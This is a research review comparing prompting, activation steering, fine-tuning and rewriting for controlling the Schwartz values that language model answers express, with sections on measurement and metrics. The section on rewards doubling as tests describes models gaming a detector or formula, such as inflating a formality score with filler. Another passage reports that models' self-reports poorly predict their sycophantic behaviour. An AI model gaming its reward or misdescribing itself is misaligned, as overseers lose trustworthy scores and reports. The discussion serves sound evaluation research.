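# Fine-grained control of the values a language model expresses: prompting, activation steering, fine-tuning and rewriting compared

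## Value profiles and the four places to intervene

Large language models answer many questions that have no single right answer, and any answer to such a question favours some values over others. Researchers have been trying to control how strongly the answer expresses each value, so that it fits a particular person, group or organisation. They do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal computation while it runs, training the model further, or having a second model rewrite the finished answer.

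Suppose a woman with a secure job asks whether to leave it for a new company that may fail within a year. Two equally sound answers could advise her to go, because she would shape her own work and could recover from losing a year's salary, or to stay, because her family depends on the income and she can test the idea at weekends first. The reasoning in both may be correct and start from the same facts, but the answers differ in how much weight they give to independence and novelty over safety. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a language model to generate 1,501 scenarios of this kind, instructing it to make the two sides about equally defensible. They also looked for such conflicts in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 25% of the requests for personal advice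 contained one.

Without any instruction about values, a model's answer to the woman will still favour some values over others. The usual training methods fit a model to averaged human preferences, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many models of the time skewed towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives.

### What a value is

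Much of this research takes its definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines them as desirable goals that vary in importance and guide a person's life across situations. For example, a person who values security considers it when weighing a job offer, a mortgage or a vote. People hold many values at once and differ mainly in how they rank them. A value profile is a list of values that records how important each one is to a person or group, or in a text.

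A preference is narrower than a value. It concerns a particular choice, such as a job at a new company over a job at an old one, and two people can share it for different reasons, one wanting independence and the other money. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, argue that values explain why people choose as they do, while preferences often depend on the context in which they are elicited. If they are right, a value profile should carry over to questions the person has never answered, while a record of past choices may not.

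Personality traits describe how someone tends to behave, not what they value, so a timid person can still prize adventure. But traits and values overlap. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) notes a strong correlation between valuing self-direction and the trait of openness. In a reanalysis, only independence of thought accounted for this correlation, not independence of action.

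Demographic groups are a poor stand-in for values, at least in the one direct test on advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave a small open model the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, then correlated the user's ranking of values with the ranking expressed in the answer. The correlation was 0.133, compared with 0.131 when the model was given no information about the user. Writing style is also separate from values, since advice to stay can be blunt or warm, long or short.

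### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's original 1992 theory has 10 basic values. The refined 2012 theory divides the same range of values into 19, and in both versions the values fall into four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | The 10 values | The 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| | Stimulation | Stimulation |
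| Shared with self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| | Conformity | Conformity to rules; avoiding upset to others |
| | Tradition | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
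| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Dependability; caring |
| | Universalism | Concern for all people; protection of nature; tolerance |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row on the circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation. Distant values tend to conflict, so openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz based the order on whether people experience conflict or compatibility when they try to express two values in one decision or action. For example, someone who defies authority acts on self-direction and stimulation, but cannot act on conformity at the same time.

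Schwartz reports evidence from samples in 67 nations that this structure describes human values. Schwartz and colleagues treat the values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, which researchers can divide into 4, 10 or 19 parts depending on their purpose. They tested the 19-part version on 6,059 people in 10 countries, most of them university students, and the results largely supported the predicted order. They also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not always the one that conflicts with it most.

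The phrase "a single decision" matters most for controlling a text, because a person can act on stimulation one month and on security the next, but a recommendation must favour one of them. The answer to the woman may discuss both her independence and her family's safety at length, but if it advises her to resign, it puts one ahead of the other. No single answer can therefore meet a target profile that asks for the highest possible support for both. The circle also implies that changing one value changes others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect each value they target to pull an answer towards its neighbours and away from its opposites, so even a perfect method would shift some unrequested values because of how the values are related.

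### Profiles as numbers and as prose

A profile vector represents a value profile with one number per value. Some papers call this a "value vector", a name that others use for a direction inside the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh derive theirs from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read descriptions of other people and rate how much they resemble each one on a scale from 1 to 6. They average the ratings for each of the 19 values, then subtract the person's own mean. If the woman in the example averaged 4.2 across all values, 5.3 on self-direction in action and 3.0 on personal security, her vector would contain +1.1 and −1.2 for those two values.

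Her negative score for personal security means that she ranks it below her other values, though she may still care about it a good deal. Kim and colleagues score a text's intensity, or how strongly it supports or opposes a value, from −10 to 10, and there a negative score means opposition. Turning a person's profile into a target for a text therefore requires deciding how the text should treat a low-priority value. The text could leave security out, mention it briefly or argue against it, and the questionnaire doesn't show which she would want.

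The alternative is to describe the person in ordinary language. A sentence such as "she would rather fail at something of her own than succeed at someone else's" fits no single entry in a list of 19, and she can read it and correct it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much such descriptions lose. They drew on six existing datasets, which include people's answers to survey questions, moral judgements and ratings of hateful or toxic text. One language model compressed a sample of each person's ratings into a short description of the values behind them. A second model then predicted the same person's other ratings from the description. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the prediction error (strictly, the cross-entropy) below that of a model with no information about the person:

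$$I(\text{profile}) = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}, \text{profile})$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the original ratings gives the share that is preserved after compression. This share exceeded 70% on all four large datasets when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the descriptions. Descriptions by two smaller models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave no significant improvement on one of the four. The descriptions also carried more information than demographic details on every dataset that had such details, except a US opinion survey where political affiliation predicted the answers well.

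The test measured how well a model could predict these multiple-choice ratings. A model that can predict from a description that the woman would resign may still write her an answer that leans towards staying.

### Steerability with intensity

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers, here the case for going and the case for staying. A distributionally pluralistic model advises resignation as often as a reference population would. Value control concerns the third, steerable pluralism, in which the model is given a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and produces an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute.

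The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes fidelity to the specified condition the central criterion and treats a change in the output as insufficient. An answer may become more adventurous when the prompt mentions adventure and still not match what was requested.

Kim and colleagues turn fidelity into something measurable by adding strength. Let $x$ be the question, and let each request be a pair $(a_i, \lambda_i)$ of a value and an intensity. A model $M$ is steerable if its answer

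$$y \sim M(x, \{(a_i, \lambda_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}) \quad \text{satisfies} \quad I(y \mid x, a_i) \approx \lambda_i \quad \text{for all } i.$$

The function $I$ measures how intensely the answer expresses a value. A request for self-direction at +7 and personal security at +2 succeeds if the measured intensities are near 7 and 2. An answer that scores 9 and −4 fails, even though it ranks the two values in the right order. The definition doesn't specify how close "≈" requires the intensities to be to their targets. It also constrains only the values in the request, so an answer that hit both targets would pass even if it also became hostile to tradition. The result depends entirely on $I$, which is usually a second language model.

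All of this concerns expressed values, the values that a reader or a measuring model finds in the text. Value control doesn't require knowing whether a language model holds any values. Some researchers do require more than the right outputs. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, counts steering as faithful only if the model adopts an organisation's policy instead of imitating its outputs. In one domain, models reached similar decision accuracy even though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched the policy. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about the process that produced them, which matters for predicting how the same model will answer a different question.

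### Where the four methods act

A language model receives text and produces text. The input normally begins with a system prompt, which gives the service operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. The model splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The lists of numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and current models have billions of them. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them by training the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

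Prompting acts on the input. The system prompt or the user's message names the values to favour, and the weights stay the same. This requires only the ability to send the model text. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, showed that prompting alone can shift the values in a model's replies, and they regard fine-tuning as too static for values that change from one situation to the next. To use a profile vector in a prompt, it must first be put into words. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do this by giving each value a label, from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority". They also test a shorter top-k value prompt, which names only the few values that matter both to the user and to the question.

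Activation steering intervenes in the middle of the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses a value strongly and one that does not, and takes the difference between the resulting activations as the value direction $v$. While the model generates its answer, a program adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ at chosen layers, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength of the steering, but doubling it may not double the measured intensity of the value. The researcher must run the model on hardware they control, with software that can change the activations mid-computation.

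Fine-tuning changes the model's weights or adds a small number of new ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh train one LoRA adapter per value. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and they can swap or combine adapters. They train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Fine-tuning requires training data, computing power, and either access to the weights or a vendor willing to run the training.

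Rewriting changes a model's output without changing the model itself. In *VISA* (2026), a detector estimates the value profile of the original answer, and a separate model rewrites the answer to match a target profile. This split is meant to separate getting the facts right from expressing the values. A rewriter needs only the finished text from the first model, so it can work on any model's output. But *VISA* trains its rewriter, which requires a second model whose weights can be changed.

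The methods available to a user depend on whether the model's weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can use all four on an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Closed models run on the vendor's computers, and most of their users are limited to prompting and rewriting. Some vendors also sell fine-tuning, in which they train a private copy of the model on the customer's examples. OpenAI, which runs the largest such service, will restrict the creation of new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and according to its *Deprecations* notice, existing fine-tuned models will run only until the company retires their base models. Tessl, a software vendor, reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

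Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting, activation steering and LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. They could run only the prompting conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because the model is closed. Most direct comparisons have this limit, and it is unknown whether their rankings carry over to the largest models.

### Precision, stability and cost

Precision is how closely the expressed values match the target profile in order and strength, and how little other values change. Miscalibration and side effects both reduce it. Miscalibration is changing what was requested too much or too little, as when a request for mild support for independence produces strong advocacy. A side effect is a change nobody requested. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured the two separately for features of text such as reading difficulty and formality.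 Within model families, miscalibration decreased somewhat, but side effects remained severe in every model tested. These features are not values, but the finding is a reason to check the values nobody asked to change as carefully as the requested ones.

Stability is whether the expressed profile persists. A model's answers may fit the woman's priorities when she asks about her job but stop fitting them when she asks about her parents' care, rewords the question, talks for an hour or pastes in a document with contrary instructions. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also shift its expressed values unintentionally, which researchers call value drift.

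The last criterion is how much general capability the model loses. Training or steering a model towards desired behaviour can reduce its knowledge or skill, a loss known as the alignment tax. The woman needs an answer that weighs independence as she does and is also right about her notice period and her pension.

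## Measuring the values a text expresses

A score such as +7 for how strongly an answer to the woman supports self-direction comes from a measuring instrument. Researchers use four kinds: questionnaires that the model fills in, classifiers trained to detect values, language models that rate a text, and language models that rank it against other texts. A steering method can only look as precise as the instrument used to score it, and some of these instruments are quite rough.

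### Questionnaires

Psychologists wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people. To give it to a language model, researchers put each description into a prompt, ask the model for the same rating and calculate its profile as they would a person's. This takes little effort and lets them compare the model with a large body of human answers.

The questionnaire records what a model writes about itself, but value control concerns what it writes when someone asks for advice. A model instructed in its system prompt to favour security can rate every security item highly just by matching the words, and still advise the woman to resign. Kim and colleagues argue that fixed questionnaires like this test a model's knowledge about values more than the values it expresses. The results also depend on the wording of the items, which may have appeared in the model's training data.

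*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports about themselves with their measured behaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The self-reports were almost useless for predicting behaviour, scoring +0.04 on average, while the average behaviour of other models scored +0.53. Asking for paired comparisons raised the self-reports' score to +0.22. Even with a record of its own past behaviour, a model predicted itself slightly worse (+0.19) than an analyst did from the same record (+0.28). The behaviours tested were not Schwartz values, so the gap may be a different size for those, but values questionnaires rely on the same kind of self-report.

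Direct questions can also miss whole values. An earlier study asked models to list the words that best represented their value systems. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) searched those lists for Schwartz's values and found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. Indirect questions set in a particular context brought out all three, including the one that matters most to the woman. In people, self-reports go wrong because respondents prefer socially acceptable answers and because some values only become apparent in situations where they are relevant. The same causes may or may not apply to models.

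### Detectors and rating judges

Abbo and Belpaeme measured values in the text itself with a trained detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification. It takes a sentence and the name of a Schwartz value, and outputs 1 for alignment with the value, −1 for opposition and 0 for neutrality. On the test set of ValueNet, a collection of short labelled texts, it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.66. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false ones.) Accuracy ranged from 0.51 for security to 0.82 for conformity. The detector is weaker on conformity than 0.82 suggests, because its F1 there falls to 0.57 when the three labels count equally, so it does well on the most common label and badly on at least one of the others.

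Detectors need little enough compute to run on thousands of answers, and *VISA* builds its rewriting system around one. But three labels can't separate mild support from strong advocacy, and Abbo and Belpaeme reduce them to two by counting both opposition and neutrality as absence of the value. The training texts are also short. One ValueNet example, about a boy who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, is labelled as support for achievement. Classifying such a text is rather different from classifying an answer that argues for resigning, concedes the risk and then recommends saving for three months first.

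A general-purpose language model can rate how strongly a text expresses a value if the researcher gives it the text, a definition of the value and a scale. This method needs no training data and works for any value that someone can define in a sentence. Kim and colleagues tested how reliable these ratings are. For each Schwartz value, they sampled 10,000 texts and had several models score them from −10 to 10, either by direct rating or by ranking texts against each other. They then compared the scores across models, across rewordings of the prompt, and with ValueNet's human labels.

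| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance of a text's score across models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between a text's highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips (one model finds support, another opposition) | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change in score when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

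A variance of 12.6 means a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so changing the judge could turn a success at +7 into a failure at +3. Ranking does better on every measure, but its sign-flip rate of 29% is still high for a method meant to measure strength. Part of the improvement may come from averaging, because a ranking score pools many comparisons. Kim and colleagues don't mention having the rating judges score a text more than once, and averaging many ratings of each text might narrow the gap.

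### Ranking against reference texts

Kim and colleagues prefer ranking because models that disagree about a text's absolute score often agree about which of two texts supports a value more. To turn these orderings into scores, they use the Plackett-Luce model. It gives each text $i$ a hidden intensity $\theta_i$. If a judge orders $k$ texts and we number them 1 to $k$ in that order, most supportive first, the probability of the ordering is

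$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(\theta_j)}{\exp(\theta_j) + \exp(\theta_{j+1}) + \cdots + \exp(\theta_k)}.$$

The formula fills the ordering one place at a time. A text's chance of taking the top place is proportional to $\exp(\theta)$. The formula then removes that text and fills the next place from the remaining texts in the same way. If three texts have intensities of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 × 1, or about 0.49, while the probability of the reverse order is about 0.02. The model therefore allows for ranking mistakes, which are most likely between texts of similar intensity. Fitting the model means finding the intensities that make the observed orderings most probable. With only two texts at a time, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings.

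The evaluator in *VALUEFLOW* depends on a database of reference texts. Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values from four theories and had five open models compare them in pairs. They then fitted an intensity score for each text to these comparisons and rescaled the scores to run from −10 to 10. A panel of seven models checked the results, and people reviewed any score that at least two of the models had flagged. A text about reporting a cheater in college, for example, scores +4.1 for the duty of justice.

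To score a new answer, the evaluator draws five reference texts spread across the scale and asks a judge model to order all six. It does this three times, drawing new references each time. The references' scores are fixed, so the answer's intensity is the only unknown in the formula. The evaluator picks the value that best fits the three orderings. If the judge keeps placing the answer to the woman between references at +3 and +7 for self-direction, its score will fall between them. Kim and colleagues chose Google's Gemma 3 27B as the judge because, of the models they tried, it was the least biased by a text's position in the prompt.

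Kim and colleagues also checked the method against 25 human evaluators. The database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for four models that rated the texts directly. People and the evaluator agreed on 85.3% of pairwise comparisons. The average gap in intensity was 6.44 points where they agreed and 2.80 where they disagreed, so disagreements tended to involve closer pairs. When people sorted texts into six ordered bands, the evaluator put 60.8% in the same band and 86.7% in the same or a neighbouring one. The evaluator can usually tell strong support from opposition, but a difference of a point or two between steering methods means little for any single text. The example they print from the rating task is a single sentence, much shorter than most advice.

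The scores have two limitations. Rescaling sets zero at the average score of the texts collected for a value, so zero marks neutrality only if the supporting and opposing texts balance, which Kim and colleagues tried to arrange. They also fit each value separately and warn that the scores don't share a common scale across values, so an answer that scores +6 on self-direction and +4 on security doesn't necessarily prioritize self-direction over security.

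The same mathematics can rank values instead of texts. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Tim fitted a Bradley-Terry model to an existing set of 43,960 questions. Each question sets two values against each other, and a language model grades how strongly the answer expresses each one. The rankings predicted which value would win on held-out questions with accuracy ranging from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, where chance is 50%. In longer conversations, tested on only 20 pairs of values, the rankings still predicted most models' choices better than chance, but predicted differences between models only in some cases. A model's written answers can therefore help predict its other written answers, although a single ranking of values describes some models much better than others.

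### Comparing an answer with its target

An instrument produces a profile vector $o$ for the answer. Five measures are commonly used to judge how close $o$ is to the target $t$, and each leaves something out.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two vectors:

$$\cos(t,o) = \frac{t \cdot o}{\|t\|\,\|o\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the requested and expressed value vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their magnitude, so an answer that expresses every value at a tenth of the requested intensity still scores 1.

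Euclidean (L2) distance, $\|t-o\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-o_i)^2}$, does measure strength. But it combines all the errors into one number, which doesn't show whether the answer expressed the requested values too weakly or expressed values that weren't requested. It also barely penalizes an answer that ignores the request when the target is mild, because such an answer is still close to the target.

Spearman correlation replaces the numbers with ranks and correlates the ranks. The low correlations that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found for demographic prompts are Spearman correlations. This measure is useful when only the order of priorities matters, but it discards the distances between them, so swapping two adjacent values lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they are nearly equal or far apart in strength.

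Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

A profile with negative entries is not a distribution, so it needs converting first, often with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{t_i}/\sum_j e^{t_j}$. This conversion loses the overall level, because adding 3 to every entry gives the same distribution. An answer that endorses every value can therefore look the same as one that opposes every value.

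Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the target's $k$ highest values that are also among the answer's $k$ highest. It is easy to explain to a user, but it ignores values ranked below the top $k$, so it can miss open hostility to a value the user cares about moderately.

This example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the woman's target for self-direction, achievement, tradition and personal security is (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the unsteered answer is neutral on all four. Output A is (0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25), which has the right proportions at half the strength. Output B is (1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which makes the three requested changes exactly but adds unrequested support for tradition.

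| Measure | Output A | Output B | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.93 | A |
| L2 distance | 0.61 | 0.50 | B |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (after softmax) | 0.009 | 0.005 | B |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 | Neither |

A's only error is miscalibration, and B's is a side effect. Cosine similarity and L2 distance rank the two in opposite orders. Neither ranking is wrong, because the woman might well prefer a lukewarm answer to one that lectures her about tradition, or she might not, and no formula can determine which. However, a study that reports only cosine similarity will favour methods that barely change the text, as long as they change it in the right proportions.

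None of the five accounts for Schwartz's circle. When the target is self-direction, unintended support for stimulation, its neighbour, is penalised as much as the same amount of support for conformity. They also depend on a given score meaning the same thing for every value, which *VALUEFLOW* does not guarantee.

### Miscalibration and side effects across models

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* splits the error into its two parts instead of choosing one measure. Let $z_0$ be the profile of the original text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat{z}$ the profile of the output. The requested movement is $u = z^* - z_0$, the error is $e = z^* - \hat{z}$, and the steering error is the L2 distance $\|e\|$. Then

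$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\left\| e - \frac{e \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u \right\|}{\|\hat{z} - z_0\|}.$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the movement requested. Orthogonality, the study's measure of side effects, is the error perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the actual movement. Output A scores 0.50 on miscalibration and 0 on orthogonality, while output B scores 0 on miscalibration and 0.38 on orthogonality.

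The study applied this to simple text properties, not to values. Its goal space has four dimensions, each computed by a fixed formula: reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary, and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The researchers chose formulas so that a bad score would reflect the model under test and not an erratic judge. They rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and sampled goals evenly, so that unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. The main test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each, and every goal changed three of the four properties.

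The models came from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and none was newer than spring 2025. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Miscalibration fell with size, from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely improved. Llama 3.3 70B also had the best median orthogonality, 0.718, which means its typical output moved about 45 degrees away from the requested direction.

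Many of these side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing. Hard texts tend to be formal, and when the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, it also made the text more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A text can be hard and informal under these formulas, so the link comes from the model rather than the task. With values, it would be difficult to tell which of the two a link comes from, because Schwartz's theory predicts that some values do move together.

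Better prompts improved only calibration. Removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding specific editing instructions cut the 8B model's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the 8B model reached an error of 0.404, lower than any larger model achieved with one attempt. The 8B model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely did, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

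The researchers then tried to make good rewrites common using reinforcement learning. This method samples many outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a LoRA adapter on two properties, reading difficulty and formality. Each request asked for one change, and the model was rewarded for low steering error. The table gives mean scores on 1,024 requests about unseen texts. These scores aren't comparable with the figures above because this task was easier than the main test.

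| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error removed most of the miscalibration but barely changed the side effects. This is partly because the model copied the source in 13.2% of cases before training and in none after, and an unchanged text has a miscalibration of exactly 1 and no side effects. The trained model was an improvement because it made much larger changes with a similar share of side effects. Rewarding a reduction in only one of the two errors reduced that error but increased the other.

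*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* also counts it as a success that training nearly closed a gap between two kinds of request. Orthogonality went from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved difficulty and formality together, and from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that moved them apart. Nearly all of the narrowing came from worse results on the first kind, which had been easier.

### When the reward is also the test

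In that experiment the same formulas supplied the reward during training and the score at the end. Any study that trains a model against a value detector and then reports the detector's score has the same problem. Write the detector's score for a text $y$ as

$$D(y) = V(y) + \varepsilon(y),$$

where $V$ is the intensity that a careful reader would find and $\varepsilon$ is the detector's error. Training favours texts with a high $D$, and a model can raise $D$ by expressing the value more strongly or by finding wording that the detector overrates. If $D$ is also the test, the two look identical. Testing on new questions doesn't help much, because the detector's errors follow it to the new questions.

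In one example, which the researchers picked because it was extreme, the trained Llama model was asked to make a news story less formal and turned "thrust into the limelight" into "totally getting roasted". Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, and the formality formula counts both. The filler also lengthened the sentences and raised the reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6. A reader would probably agree that the text became less formal, but it is much less clear that they would call it a good informal version of the story. The researchers checked the formulas against a language-model judge, which agreed on the direction of change in 67% to 84% of cases, but they used rewrites from the untrained model, which had not yet been optimised against the formulas.

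A formula for formality can be inspected, but nobody has mapped the errors of a value detector that is right about security only half the time. Training a model to raise the detector's score will tend to reward outputs that exploit those errors. The same problem can arise without training. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest their detector's score as a target for automatic prompt improvement, which could favor prompts that score well because of the detector's errors. Keeping the best of 128 attempts according to the test score carries the same risk.

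*VALUEFLOW* has a weaker version of the problem. In one of its two prompting conditions, the model under test reads sample texts from the same database that supplies the references for scoring, so an answer that echoes the samples may be scored close to the matching references. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, is also one of the ten models tested and is in the most steerable group. Neither overlap seems to have driven the results. Prompts built from sample texts produced smaller shifts than plain descriptions of the value, and three models from other families were also in the most steerable group.

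The obvious remedy is to test with a measure that was not used in training, preferably one built from different data. A second language model is the cheapest choice, but language models are trained on much the same text and may give the same phrases too high a score. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and human readers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their judges against people partly for this reason. Few studies of value control have done so on the outputs of models trained against a detector.

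## Stating the values in the prompt

The most direct way to control the values in an answer is to ask for them. A prompt can name a value, describe a person who holds it, state how strongly that person holds it, or supply things the user has written and leave the model to infer the user's values from them. For the woman deciding whether to resign, the four forms might look like this.

| Form | Example |
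|---|---|
| Naming a value | "Reply in a way that fits the value 'self-direction'." |
| Describing a person (value anchoring) | "Answer as a person who makes her own decisions about her life." |
| Adding strength | "Answer as a person who slightly values her own safety." |
| Sample texts | "The user has written: 'I'd rather fail at something of my own.' Infer what she values, then answer." |

The forms differ in how much they leave the model to infer. A value's name alone does not specify how strongly to express that value or any other, and a few sample sentences may fit several different value profiles.

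### Naming a value

Abbo and Belpaeme tested the simplest form of stating a value in the prompt on 1,000 short everyday dialogues. Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model with 13 billion weights, wrote the next turn of each dialogue. The baseline prompt asked only for a short response, while the value prompt also asked for the response to align with a named Schwartz value. They repeated this for all 10 values.

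Their score compares the values present before and after the model's turn. For each value $v$, the detector sorts the dialogues into those where the value was absent and then appeared (gains, $G_v$), was present both times (retained, $R_v$), was present and then disappeared (losses, $L_v$), or never appeared (neutral, $N_v$). The score is

$$S_v = G_v + R_v - L_v - \tfrac{1}{2}N_v.$$

The score penalizes a value that never appears (neutral) half as much as one that disappears (lost), because the value may not apply in a short exchange. The score is then rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result on those dialogues and 1 is the best. For self-direction, the baseline prompt produced 175 gained, 192 retained, 118 lost and 515 neutral results, which gives a score of −8.5, or 0.39 after rescaling. Naming the value raised the gains to 550 and cut the losses to 18, for a rescaled score of 0.85.

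The average score across the 10 values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction improved most, and conformity improved least, from 0.44 to 0.54. Universalism had the second-smallest gain in Abbo and Belpaeme's table, probably because it started at 0.81 and had little room to rise, although they list it among the values that benefited more.

The score measures only whether the requested value is present, so it gives no evidence about how strongly the value is expressed or what happened to the other nine. The detector takes both the reply and the preceding turn as input, so it may attribute to the model a value that the other speaker expressed. The result is still decent evidence that naming a value makes it appear more often, at least in one older model.

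### Describing a person who holds it

Schwartz's circle describes which values people tend to hold together. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers within one session follow the same patterns. They gave six models a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with three items for each of the 19 values, and ran each of five prompts 300 times.

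The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other prompts told the model to answer as someone with a particular title and surname, as someone with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model invented beforehand, or as a person who holds one value. Rozen and colleagues call the last prompt value anchoring. They took the value descriptions, such as "obeying all rules and laws", from a different questionnaire so that the prompt did not repeat the items the model was about to rate.

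For each prompt, they correlated every pair of values across the 300 runs and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. A map made the same way for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups forms Schwartz's circle. The table shows how far each model's map lay from the human one after they rotated the two into alignment. The figures are sums of squared distances, so lower is better. They come from runs sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness.

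| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Invented character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

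Anchoring came first in four models, tied for first in GPT-4 and came a close second in the larger Gemma. The plain prompt came last or nearly last in every model. Rozen and colleagues found that its answers hardly varied between runs and were inconsistent across items meant to measure the same value. With that prompt, GPT-4 also ranked conformity to rules first and caring 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first. But the plain prompt did badly partly because of the test's design. Correlations between values describe how people differ from one another, and running the same prompt 300 times is unlikely to produce answers that vary like those of 300 different people.

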